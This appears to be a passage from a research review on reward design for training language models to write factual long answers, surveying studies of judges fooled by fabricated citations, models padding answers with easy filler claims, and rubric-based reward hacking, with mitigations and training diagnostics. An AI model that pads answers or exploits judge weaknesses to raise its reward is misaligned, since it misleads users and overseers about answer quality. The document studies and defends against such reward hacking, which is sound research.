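The most direct evidence is in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They took 500 pairs of correct and incorrect answers based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A language model added fabricated citations, institutional references and scholarly jargon to the incorrect answers and left the correct ones plain. Three judges then chose between the two answers in each pair.

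| Judge | Chose the correct answer | With a warning about false authority | When the wrong answer was merely assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 92.8% |

Gemma did no better than chance. The experiment has no version with both answers left plain, so the exact effect of the citations is unknown. The last column gives some idea of it, because it comes from a separate set that also used TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers sounded certain and the correct ones hesitant. The judges did far better on that set.

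Yin and colleagues also asked each judge to review its own verdict for bias, which helped less than warning it in advance. Claude corrected only 28 of its 106 mistakes. It typically recognized that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. This is worrying for a relevance term, which relies on much the same judgment.

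Other studies show a less uniform effect. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attached authoritative statements to incorrect answers and found that reasoning models were more easily swayed on factual questions than on questions about human preference. On one preference dataset, accuracy rose by 8%, perhaps because the references prompted the model to check more carefully. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which appeals to authority raised judges' scores even when the prompt warned against them, and others in which judges penalized answers that expressed uncertainty.

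*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) tested how seven models assess single claims with and without citations. Citations made the Gemma models and Phi-4 more likely to misjudge false claims, and Llama, Claude and GPT less likely to. Fabricated citations attached to true claims made every model more likely to deny the claim, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Claude looks more resistant here than in Yin's comparison, possibly because assessing one claim is a different task from choosing between two answers.

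Judges can also undervalue accuracy even when an answer contains no fake references. In an example from Chen, Asai and colleagues, correcting a factual error raised a judge's rating by only 0.1 on a 0-to-10 scale. When they trained Qwen3-8B on that judge's ratings alone, the share of incorrect claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%.

None of this shows that rewards cause models to invent references. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, comes closest to asking whether they do. On 900 questions, asking for citations raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. A simple preference model that used only surface features of the citations, not whether they existed, preferred the post-trained output 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. Naboulsi still answers the title's question with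 "possibly, but not proven". Ordinary instruction-following could produce the same pattern, and the study didn't change the reward during training.

In a combined reward, the verifier can outweigh the judge. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, adding one unsupported detail to an answer with 10 supported claims out of 15 lowers its smoothed precision by 0.037. Winning the judge's comparison adds 0.1 to the reward, so the detail would have to raise the chance of winning by 37 percentage points to offset the loss. In an answer with 29 supported claims out of 40, 17 points would be enough. If the extractor skips the detail or the verifier penalizes only contradictions, any increase in the chance of winning raises the expected reward.

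### True claims that search can't confirm

Counting missing evidence against a claim discourages invention, but it also penalizes true claims about obscure matters. Amatya and colleagues found wrong rejections in their audit of VeriScore, but their findings understate this problem. The annotators could use only the evidence they were given, and they counted a claim as unsupported if that evidence didn't settle it. The audit therefore caught only claims that VeriScore rejected despite having the evidence, and missed true claims for which the search found nothing.

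Measured precision also depends heavily on the choice of evidence. When the team checked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the untrained model's precision fell from 0.351 to 0.140. Some of the claims that lost support were probably off-topic filler, which an article about the person wouldn't contain, but others must have been true facts that the article or the retrieved passages left out. The ranking of the models also changed, with the one trained with Chen and colleagues' reward moving from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it.

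A model may correctly and confidently name the engineer who warned about the deck, but if the only record is an undigitized report, the claim lowers the reward. Training on such a reward should therefore push a model towards well-documented facts.

Penalizing only contradictions would remove that pressure. Chen, Asai and colleagues tried the claim-by-claim version partly because a failed search then affects all answers equally. But a verifier that has found nothing about either the engineer's warning or Harold Pruitt can't distinguish between them, so a rule that doesn't penalize one won't penalize the other.

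## What training runs show, and how to tell that a model pads

Even when padding would raise the reward, a model may not learn to pad during training. The clearest evidence that one did comes from an experiment Chen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on five versions of their reward and compared the results.

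### Five versions of one reward

Llama 4, a larger model, wrote about 7,000 training questions, such as why some materials conduct electricity better than others. For 3,000 of them, the small model wrote ten answers each and learned to imitate the one with the highest precision. Chen and colleagues then trained it on the other 4,000 with reinforcement learning. They tested each version on six benchmarks, and GPT-4o compared its answers with the untrained model's. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model wins, so 50% means the two models tie overall.

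| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

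Rewarding precision alone cut unsupported claims by more than half and increased supported ones, but the judge still preferred the untrained model's answers more often than not. Adding a detail term to the reward further improved both precision and detail, but the trained model's win rate against the untrained model fell to 36.9%.

Precision rose when the reward started to favor more claims, even though one would expect a model that adds more facts to make more mistakes. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found that the model was including more general statements, which were correct but less relevant to the question.

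The model rewarded for both precision and detail made 8.3 more supported claims per answer than the one rewarded for precision alone, but only 0.4 more unsupported ones. About 95% of the additional claims were therefore supported, compared with about 75% of the precision-only model's claims. This training gives the model scores but no new facts, so the additional claims were probably more reliable because they were easy.

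With the relevance term in place, the extra claims look more like the ones the model makes without the detail term. Adding the detail term at λ = 0.01 brought 3.8 more supported claims and 2.0 more unsupported ones, so about 66% of the added claims were supported. At λ = 0.1, 71% were. Both are close to the 73% of claims that were supported without the detail term. These percentages are rough because they come from differences between the averages of separate runs.

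Chen and colleagues say that reward hacking returned at λ = 0.1, where the win rate dropped to 45.7%. Judging by the pass rate, it seems to have taken a different form there. The model made 61 claims per answer, and they were about as accurate as before, but many may have been on-topic yet unnecessary details.

### Other explanations for the falling win rate

A win rate measures overall preference, so it can fall for reasons other than padding. The judge may, for instance, favor invented specifics. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the untrained model lists the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist at Bellevue Hospital in New York. A judge that doesn't check facts could prefer that answer to a more careful one. That preference might explain some of the drop to 43.5%, but not the further drop to 36.9%, because the two trained models made almost the same number of unsupported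 claims.

Length doesn't explain the drop either. The model trained on all three terms with λ = 0.1 made many more claims than the one trained on only precision and detail, and won more often. The supervised stage is also an unlikely cause, since the model won 51.0% of comparisons after that stage alone. The choice of benchmark prompts is unlikely to explain the gap because, with this many prompts, the sampling error of each average win rate is roughly 1.3 points. The results could still vary between training runs, and the ablation doesn't measure that variation.

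A general loss of quality is harder to rule out. Chen and colleagues also trained a model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They chose pairs that differed in precision by more than 10 points and in length by at most 10%, and did not reward detail. The model made slightly more supported claims than the untrained one (25.7 against 23.5) but won only 37.8% of comparisons. It may have replaced difficult claims with vague ones, or its writing may have become worse in some other way.

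Padding is the best explanation for the drop in win rate from 43.5% to 36.9%, given the pass rate of the added claims and what the authors saw in the answers. Adding the relevance term restored the win rate, but this doesn't confirm that padding caused the drop. The term's judge scores overall quality, so the term could have removed padding, improved the writing, or both. The ablation doesn't count irrelevant claims, and the study has no human evaluation, which the authors say would be too expensive.

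The main model, whose reward includes the relevance term, may also pad some answers without this showing in the averages. On Factory-Hard, a set of difficult, human-checked questions, its precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and its supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer. Yet its win rate there was 47.1%, and this was the only one of the six benchmarks where it lost more comparisons than it won. The gains may instead have come from learning to use knowledge it already had. But padding raises the reward most on questions a model knows little about, so the answers to those questions are the ones to check first.

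*Only Say What You Know* trained its comparison models with a version of this reward. Average F1@K rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3-14B, but fell slightly for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. These scores can't show whether padding contributed to the gains, because a filler claim raises F1@K as much as a useful one.

### Rewarding the number of claims, or a judge's preference

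Wang and colleagues (2025) had the opposite problem, because their all-or-nothing reward for accuracy made answers shrink, even though the reward penalized low information density. Qwen3-4B went from 16.6 claims per biography to 8.0, and from 22.6 to 14.7 claims per answer on LongFact, whose questions call for several paragraphs. The researchers read the biographies and found that the model had learned to refuse about 30% of the requests. Their scoring counts a refusal as fully correct because it contains no false claims.

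One of the two other ways they tried to keep answers informative used the ratio of the number of claims in an answer to the number in the untrained model's answer. Answers got longer, mainly late in training, but accuracy was the lowest of the three options on all three of their long-answer benchmarks. In their main results, accuracy means the share of answers with no errors, which falls as answers get longer even if each claim is as reliable as before. If each claim has a 97% chance of being right, about 74% of ten-claim answers have no errors, but only 54% of twenty-claim answers do. The lower accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the added claims were less reliable than the rest.

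It does suggest that the model was adding more than safe generalities, because those would have done little damage to accuracy. Chen and colleagues' detail term rewards only supported claims, and the claims their model produced were almost always judged supported. The ratio rewards any claim, so it gave the model less incentive to stick to safe ones. Neither result includes a count of relevant claims.

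In the second option, a model judge compared each answer with the untrained model's and gave a reward of 1 if it preferred the new answer for its information density, ignoring accuracy. Training with this reward didn't add a meaningful number of claims. Wang and colleagues suspect that the untrained model's long answers contained so many errors that the judge kept choosing the shorter, more accurate ones. The instruction to ignore accuracy makes this explanation less likely, but judges don't always follow such instructions.

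If they are right, every answer in a group would often have won the comparison, leaving longer answers with no advantage over shorter ones. Chen and colleagues' model didn't make more claims when trained with a comparison either. It made 29.0 supported claims per answer with the relevance term and 30.0 without it. A judged comparison may help keep answers on topic, but neither experiment suggests that it makes them more detailed.

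### Counting filler directly

Amatya and colleagues counted irrelevant claims. They retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published methods, including Chen and colleagues' reward, and tested each resulting model the same way. Two of the other methods, FLAME and FactAlign, train on answers that a program has already ranked or labeled. The other two, KnowRL and FAITH, use rewards designed for short questions. The long-form tests were 495 requests for biographies and 253 general instructions from Alpaca-Fact. The comparisons leave out a few prompts that at least one model failed to answer.

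VeriScore checked whether each claim was supported, and a language model labeled each one relevant or irrelevant. The average number of supported claims per answer, minus the average number that were also relevant, gives the average number of filler claims.

| Model | Biographies: supported | Biographies: filler | Alpaca-Fact: supported | Alpaca-Fact: filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 4.0 |
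| FLAME | 10.6 | 0.9 | 18.2 | 3.7 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 1.3 | 18.1 | 3.7 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 1.3 | 20.8 | 3.9 |
| Chen and colleagues' reward | 10.1 | 1.1 | 17.6 | 4.4 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

For each method that writes long answers, 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies compared contain at least one filler claim. Amatya and colleagues conclude that Chen and colleagues' reward leads to reward hacking because it rises with the number of these claims.

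The counts don't show that training caused the filler. If the trained model had learned to pad, its answers should contain more filler than the untrained model's, but its biographies contain slightly less. Filler also makes up about the same share of supported claims, 11% against 12%. It appears in 36% of the trained model's biographies, which is at the low end of the range.

The Alpaca-Fact results give a little more reason to suspect padding. Filler rose from 4.0 to 4.4 claims per answer, or from 20% to 25% of supported claims. That is a small change from a single training run. It may also have happened before reinforcement learning, since the supervised stage had already brought supported claims down to 17.1.

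This run couldn't have shown much about the full training process. It lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and updated only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In a first run without the relevance term, the average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, so the model can't have done much reward hacking. Precision on biographies rose by only 1.1 points in that run, compared with 21.2 in the original study.

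So the two studies don't conflict. Amatya and colleagues show that the reward gives credit for filler, which the untrained model was already producing. Chen and colleagues' ablation suggests that a full-length run can make padding more common when nothing rewards relevance. Testing this directly would require counting filler before and after a full-length run.

Even those counts would miss repeated facts and on-topic generalities, which pass as relevant.

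### What to log during training

To tell whether training increases padding, you need a fixed set of prompts and saved answers from the checkpoint where reinforcement learning starts. If you save only the original model's answers, you may attribute changes to reinforcement learning that came from the supervised stage before it. In the common benchmark, the original model declined to answer 81% of questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, while the model trained on Chen and colleagues' reward declined 41%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA also fell, from 42% for the original model to 23% for the trained one. Nearly all of both changes came from the supervised stage.

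Use more checkpoints early in training. Chen and colleagues' answers grew sharply at the start and then leveled off, so widely spaced checkpoints could miss most of the growth. At each checkpoint, record:

- The average number of supported and unsupported claims, the length in words, and the share of answers with no claims.
- Each term of the reward separately, since a rise in the total can hide a fall in relevance.
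- The pass rate of added claims, which is the rise in S divided by the rise in T since the saved answers. This is useful only once T has grown by several claims.
- The win rate against the saved answers, using a different judge from the one in the reward.
- The number of supported claims that are relevant and the number that are filler.
- Coverage, meaning the share of the points a good answer needs that the answer includes, for perhaps a hundred questions with hand-checked lists.
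- The number of repeated claims, and of sentences that add nothing to the question. Pham and colleagues' test for vacuous sentences can find the second kind.

Answers with no claims need to be reported separately because they can greatly change the averages. Amatya and colleagues give such answers a precision of 0, so FAITH's average precision on Alpaca-Fact is 0.101. Without those answers, it would have been 0.781.

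A fair comparison uses the same prompts, extractor, verifier and evidence source for every model. Extraction varies from run to run, so scoring the saved answers twice helps show how large a difference can arise by chance. If the comparison reports F1@K, K should also stay fixed. The model trained on Chen and colleagues' reward had one small but statistically significant gain on biographies, 0.017 in F1@K after relevance filtering, which stopped being significant when K rose from 20 to 23.

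### Patterns that suggest padding

No single number identifies padding, but some combinations are hard to explain in other ways.

| Change since the saved answers | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Supported claims rise, nearly all added claims pass, coverage is flat and the win rate falls | Padding |
| Supported and unsupported claims both rise, and precision falls | Guessing |
| Total claims fall, precision rises and more answers have no claims | Shorter answers and refusals |
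| Supported claims and coverage rise together, and the win rate holds | Useful detail |
| Precision rises, supported claims barely change and the win rate falls | Vaguer claims or worse writing |

Filler can also increase while the total number of claims stays the same, if easy claims replace difficult ones. The number of relevant supported claims then falls even though S doesn't, so it is worth logging the two separately.

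Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on their adapted version of Chen and colleagues' reward, with a detail term at λ = 0.1. The average number of factual sentences rose from 16.0 to 19.9 and coverage fell from 0.459 to 0.418, a pattern that padding could produce. But nearly all of the fall in coverage comes from one benchmark, biographies written without a source document. Coverage there dropped from about 0.39 to 0.04, and it dropped about as far with every other reward they tried, even one that rewarded only coverage, so the untrained model's score on that benchmark looks doubtful. On the other three benchmarks together, coverage rose from 0.48 to 0.55.

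The choice of judge can matter just as much. When the model was given the subject's Wikipedia article, its biographies grew from about 16 factual sentences to 27. One of the study's two judges scored coverage as almost unchanged, going from 0.82 to 0.84, while the other scored it as doubling from 0.36 to 0.73. The first result suggests that most of the new sentences were padding, but the second suggests that they were a large improvement. A human should grade some of these answers before anyone relies on either judge.

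A pattern in one run also doesn't show which part of the reward caused it. Finding out requires training a second model without the informativeness term and with everything else unchanged, as Chen and colleagues did, and preferably repeating both runs with different random seeds. The result may not carry over to another model. The reward that lengthened Qwen3-4B's answers cut those of a DeepSeek model from 19.4 factual sentences to 8.9.

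### Reading answers about obscure subjects

Reading a sample shows what kind of padding the model uses and whether the automatic labels make sense. Obscure subjects, where padding pays most, are the best place to look. One way to do this is:

1. Choose about fifty subjects for which the saved answers had the fewest supported claims.
2. Mix the saved answers with those from a later checkpoint, and hide which is which.
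3. For each answer, write one sentence saying what a reader would learn about the subject. For the Diego Suarez biography, the honest summary is "nothing".
4. Ask of each supported claim whether the reader would lose anything if you deleted it, and label the padding by type.
5. Remove the padding from both S and T and recalculate the reward. The difference is what the padding earned. For the Diego Suarez answer, smoothed precision would fall from 0.93 to 0.

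Checking for padding requires reading each answer to the end, since an admission of ignorance can come anywhere. In the Alexandre Hohagen biography, it comes after the account of his names. Some answers mix padding with useful content. In the Rangi Te Kanawa biography, the suggestion of Kiri Te Kanawa is worth keeping, but her birthplace and the opera houses where she sang are padding unless the user confirms the guess.

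Fifty answers are enough to recognize a habit of padding but not to measure a modest change in how common it is. If the share of answers with padding rose from 36% to 50%, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points with fifty answers per checkpoint and 5 points with two hundred. It is better to measure the change with the automatic counts from the full prompt set, after checking them against the answers you read.

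It also helps to include a few invented people, after searching to check that nobody notable has the same name. An honest answer would say that the model doesn't know the person. If the number of supported claims in these answers rises during training, the extra claims are almost certainly padding, because there are no facts about these people to find.

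## Rewards based on checklists of expected content

F1@K estimates recall without a list of the facts an answer should contain, so a supported claim on any subject can raise the score. A checklist provides that list, which in the Tacoma Narrows example includes the shallow deck, the steady wind and the self-reinforcing twisting. The eight-sentence answer about Tacoma, steel and other bridges covers none of these facts, so its recall is 0, and adding ten more facts of the same kind would not raise it.

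The rest of the reward can still give credit for claims that aren't on the list, however.

### How KLCF scores an answer

Researchers at Baidu built a reward called KLCF around checklists that a program writes before training starts. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a model compares each item on the list with the answer and labels it consistent, contradictory or missing. The labels give two scores:

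recall = consistent / (consistent + contradictory + missing)

precision = consistent / (consistent + contradictory)

Neither score changes when the answer adds a claim unrelated to the list. To cover those claims, a second model rates how likely each claim in the answer is to be true, from 0 to 1, without searching for evidence. The average rating is the truthfulness score. The chosen version weights recall and precision at 1/4 each and truthfulness at 1/2, and has separate terms for overall quality, format and length.

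Filler can still dilute errors because truthfulness is an average. Suppose the earlier answer, with 10 of its 15 claims supported, covers 6 of 11 checklist items and contradicts none, and the truthfulness model gives supported claims 1 and the others 0. Covering one more item adds 0.033 to the reward, 0.023 from recall and 0.010 from truthfulness. A filler claim adds only the 0.010. Ten filler claims add 0.067, about as much as covering two missing items. Under smoothed precision, they would add 0.144.

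KLCF also uses the original GRPO, which divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight answers in a group cover the same checklist items, a few filler claims could decide which answer training favors. The length penalty starts only at 850 tokens, and responses settled around 700, so it did little to stop this.

The Baidu team also tried rating only the claims that the checklist doesn't cover, and giving full marks if there are none. An answer that keeps to the list then gains nothing from filler. But if the answer already has doubtful claims off the list, filler dilutes them faster because fewer claims are rated. In the example, if six of the supported claims match the list, ten filler claims add 0.146 instead of 0.067. This version did slightly worse on most measures.

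### Where the checklist comes from

For each question, the untrained base model writes eight answers. A program extracts their claims, checks them against a copy of Wikipedia, and keeps the supported ones. A language model then receives the question and these claims, with instructions to remove duplicates and keep only claims that are essential and highly relevant. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this step reduced the average number of supported claims per question from 38 to 11.

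Only that last step checks whether claims are relevant. If the base model padded its answers, Wikipedia would support much of the padding, so the selection prompt would have to filter it out. Cutting 38 claims to 11 must remove a lot, but the paper doesn't report how many irrelevant ones remain. The risk is probably greatest for obscure subjects. If all eight answers about Diego Suarez describe what garden designers do, the selecting model can only choose among those claims or return an almost empty list. An irrelevant item on the checklist does more harm than ordinary filler, because the model is then rewarded for including it every time the question comes up.

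The list can also omit what matters most, because it includes only facts that the base model stated in at least one of eight attempts. If none of the eight answers explained the twisting, a model could reach full recall on the bridge question without explaining the collapse. The Baidu team accepts this limit because it wants to make the model state what it already knows without encouraging it to guess.

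### Whether the truthfulness score favors easy claims

The truthfulness model is given only the claim, not the question, so it can't penalize a claim for being off topic. It was trained on claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted. This excluded the roughly 17% of the 14-billion-parameter model's claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted, which probably include many obscure details. On a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims, the truthfulness model was right 83% of the time. The paper doesn't report whether the model scores generalities higher than specific facts, though a model that scores claims without looking them up probably does.

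The ablation gives some indirect evidence. These are the results on Factory-Hard, where recall@64 is the recall part of F1@K with K = 64:

| Factual terms in the reward | Precision | Recall@64 | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.31 | 0.24 | |
| Checklist recall and precision | 0.27 | 0.24 | 81.5% |
| All three | 0.35 | 0.30 | 65.5% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.49 | 0.24 | 15.3% |

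When the reward covered only truthfulness, precision rose, the number of supported claims barely changed, and the judge strongly preferred the untrained model. Vaguer claims or worse writing would produce this pattern, but some of the drop in preference may have another cause, such as a bias in the judge toward longer answers.

An example in the paper contains both useful detail and likely padding. When asked who the lawyer Amal Clooney is, the model trained with KLCF corrects her birth date, Oxford college and American law school. Its answer also includes the claims that she speaks at international forums, works with various organizations and faces criticism from some people, which would fit almost any famous human-rights lawyer.

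KLCF still did better than a reward that combined factual precision with the number of claims. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, KLCF won 79.3% of its comparisons on LongFact, while the other reward won 70.3%. On Factory-Hard, the figures were 66.5% and 61.5%. Each test had only 250 prompts, so the smaller gap could be due to chance.

### Covering everything that might be on the list

A model in training has no access to the checklist, and a reward based only on recall doesn't penalize claims that match no item. Any claim with some chance of matching an item therefore raises the expected reward, even if the chance is 1%. The best strategy is to mention everything that a checklist on the subject might include.

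Rubrics create the same incentive. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a model judge marks as met or not met, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted the 12,956 criteria for 500 medical questions by what each one requires. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%.

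The team at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on such rubrics, with a fairly accurate model as the judge. Three stronger models, which did not see the rubrics, then used a 1-to-7 scale to rate answers from before and after training.

| Quality | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
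| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The same three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

Part of this reversal comes from the instructions for judging without the rubric, under which the judge must count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, the overall rating fell by only 0.24, but conciseness fell by 1.38, so the trained model seems to be padding there too, though much less.

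The answers seem to contain more errors because they are longer. As answers to a given question met more of the presence criteria during training, they contained more claims, including more false ones, but the share of false claims hardly changed. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these are correlations and that they trained each version only once.

### Credit for content that is only on topic

Judges also give credit for items that an answer doesn't fully cover. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge marked a criterion as newly met and all three reference models disagreed. In 21.1% of them, the judge had accepted content on the right topic that didn't make the required point. On the bridge question, an example would be giving credit for "wind affects suspension bridges" when the required item is that each twist made the next one larger. In the largest group,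 32.9%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.

A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. A better judge should therefore reduce this kind of padding without removing it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edits a model's answers to 300 clinical questions and rescores them on a 100-point scale to measure how much such additions raise the score before any training. Naming a specific item from the rubric without discussing it added 7.3 points. In a similar test, adding correct and relevant material that no criterion covered added 22.7 points. If the judge had credited only what the criteria covered, that gain should have been close to zero. Some additions may have met a criterion by accident, and the judge may have credited others for being on topic.

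Sometimes the rubric itself requires padding. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric for a question about the typical age range for nursemaid's elbow, a common childhood injury. A good answer is "usually 1 to 4 years, most often 2 to 3", which would meet about four of the 16 criteria. Other criteria require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two synonyms for the injury, each used at least twice. Two more require brevity, but a model can earn more by ignoring them and meeting the rest.

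This rubric comes from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. All three studies used RubricHub rubrics for their medical training, so the results may apply less well to rubrics that experts write.

### Grouping criteria so that easy ones can't replace essential ones

When a reward adds up scores on separate criteria, a model can fail the most important one and make up the lost points by meeting easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the example of a user who writes "My baby has a fever". After training on a summed rubric, Qwen3-4B replied with 10,890 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for the case. One criterion was that advice to seek emergency care shouldn't be buried in a long answer.

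The proposed fix, ProRubric, sorts the criteria for a question into two to five groups before training. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit for a specific fault, such as delaying urgent care.

Suppose a group has eight equally weighted criteria. If their weights are simply summed, meeting one more criterion always adds an eighth of the total. After grouping, it adds the whole total, but only if the answer also meets the other seven. If the answer has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of those, it meets all seven 21% of the time. At 50% each, it does so less than 1% of the time, so meeting a few scattered easy criteria adds almost nothing to the expected reward.

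The authors tested each version on separate criteria for whether the answer suits the user (appropriateness) and on coverage of detailed rubrics.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Summed criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Summed, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
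| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing the wording of the criteria. Shortening the answers recovered almost none, so the problem isn't only length. But even with ProRubric, answers were three times as long as the untrained model's and less appropriate. The reward still adds up the groups, so a model can raise it by writing more to complete another group.

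Penalizing drift from the original model helped further. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, with answers of about 4,900 characters. The summed reward scored only 27.9 and 27.7 with the same penalty, and its answers remained long.

Grouping works less well when breadth is the goal. On ResearchQA, which tests coverage of research questions, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the summed rubric scored 62.9, though this gap is within the variation between training runs.

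### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues ignore a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a trick for meeting one criterion doesn't always work. They grade all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison fair. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger model to check progress. Without dropout, the stronger model's scores rose and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising.

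| Test | Peak, no dropout | Late average, no dropout | Late average, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the late decline, but stopping training at the peak would have given a better model on both tests. Dropout is therefore most useful to someone who can't regularly check the model with a strong judge.

The 1.9-point medical gain may be due to chance. Two runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with identical dropout settings averaged 26.2 and 23.1, a larger difference than that gain. Most other results come from single runs. The 7-point gain in science is less likely to be due to chance, and smaller models also improved there.

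Dropout is unlikely to stop padding. According to the paper's own calculation, it leaves the expected advantage of each answer unchanged, apart from a common scaling factor that GRPO mostly removes. It adds noise, mainly for answers whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. An answer that covers a bit of everything is affected least, because it scores well whichever criteria remain.

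Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because one copy can remain when the other is dropped. With two copies and a 50% dropout rate, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Yang's team therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped them together, which raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in their main comparisons.

### Listing what an answer must not contain

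A checklist can also penalize unwanted content. For the bridge question, a designer could add a penalty for "gives facts about other bridges that don't help explain the collapse." Hy-Memory, a project from October 2026, uses "trap probes" for content that must not appear, but it concerns memory writing, so it isn't direct evidence about padding in answers.

If the reward sums these items, a model can make up for a penalty by covering one more item of equal weight. ProRubric instead uses failure clauses that cancel the credit for a whole group of items. Adding a needless high-risk test to medical answers raised the summed reward by 0.3 points and lowered ProRubric's by 5.8. The clauses made less difference in training, where removing most of them lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, which is within the variation between runs.

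Changing weights within the sum didn't help. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and turning those that had rewarded needless tests into penalties left appropriateness at 25.3, compared with 26.0 before. The science rubrics already included negative weights, and training on them still made answers less appropriate.

It is also hard to predict every irrelevant thing a model might say. The model's own padded answers from earlier checkpoints are one practical source of examples. A broader option is to use the same criterion for every question. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested one that requires the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. It raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with summed criteria, nearly as much as grouping did, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. However, the criterion is nearly the same as what the test measures, so these gains look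 larger than they would on an independent measure.

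## Rewarding relevance: whole-answer scores and claim-by-claim filters

Most training questions have no checklist or rubric, but a model judge can still assess whether an answer addresses its question. A designer can add the judge's relevance score to the reward, give no reward to answers below a minimum relevance, or have each claim judged separately and credit only the relevant ones. These designs differ in how much they discourage padding and in how much harm the judge's mistakes do.

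### Adding a relevance term

Chen and colleagues' reward uses the untrained model as the judge. It writes its own answer, then decides whether the trained model's answer is better. It is prompted to ignore length and not to check facts. Because the judge compares overall quality, a padded answer can still win if it is otherwise well written. With full-length training, adding this term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%.

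Amatya and colleagues tested the same term on a smaller scale. Their first run had left it out, so they repeated the run with the term and kept the data, number of steps and other settings the same. These are the results on the prompts that both models answered:

| | Biographies, without term | Biographies, with term | Alpaca-Fact, without term | Alpaca-Fact, with term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 10.5 | 10.1 | 18.2 | 17.7 |
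| Filler claims | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Precision | 36.0% | 34.2% | 63.1% | 62.5% |

The two models also got the same grade on about 80% of the short questions, and Amatya's team found no measurable benefit. The term contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

Both studies gave the term a weight of 0.1, so the weight can't explain why they differ. The average of 0.03 also understates the term's influence, because GRPO responds to differences in reward within a group. If one answer in four wins the comparison, it gains 0.1 over the others, about as much as six fillers would add in the worked example.

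Training length is a better explanation. Both smaller runs were only about a tenth as long as the original, and the run without the term had barely changed the model, so there was little new padding for the term to prevent.

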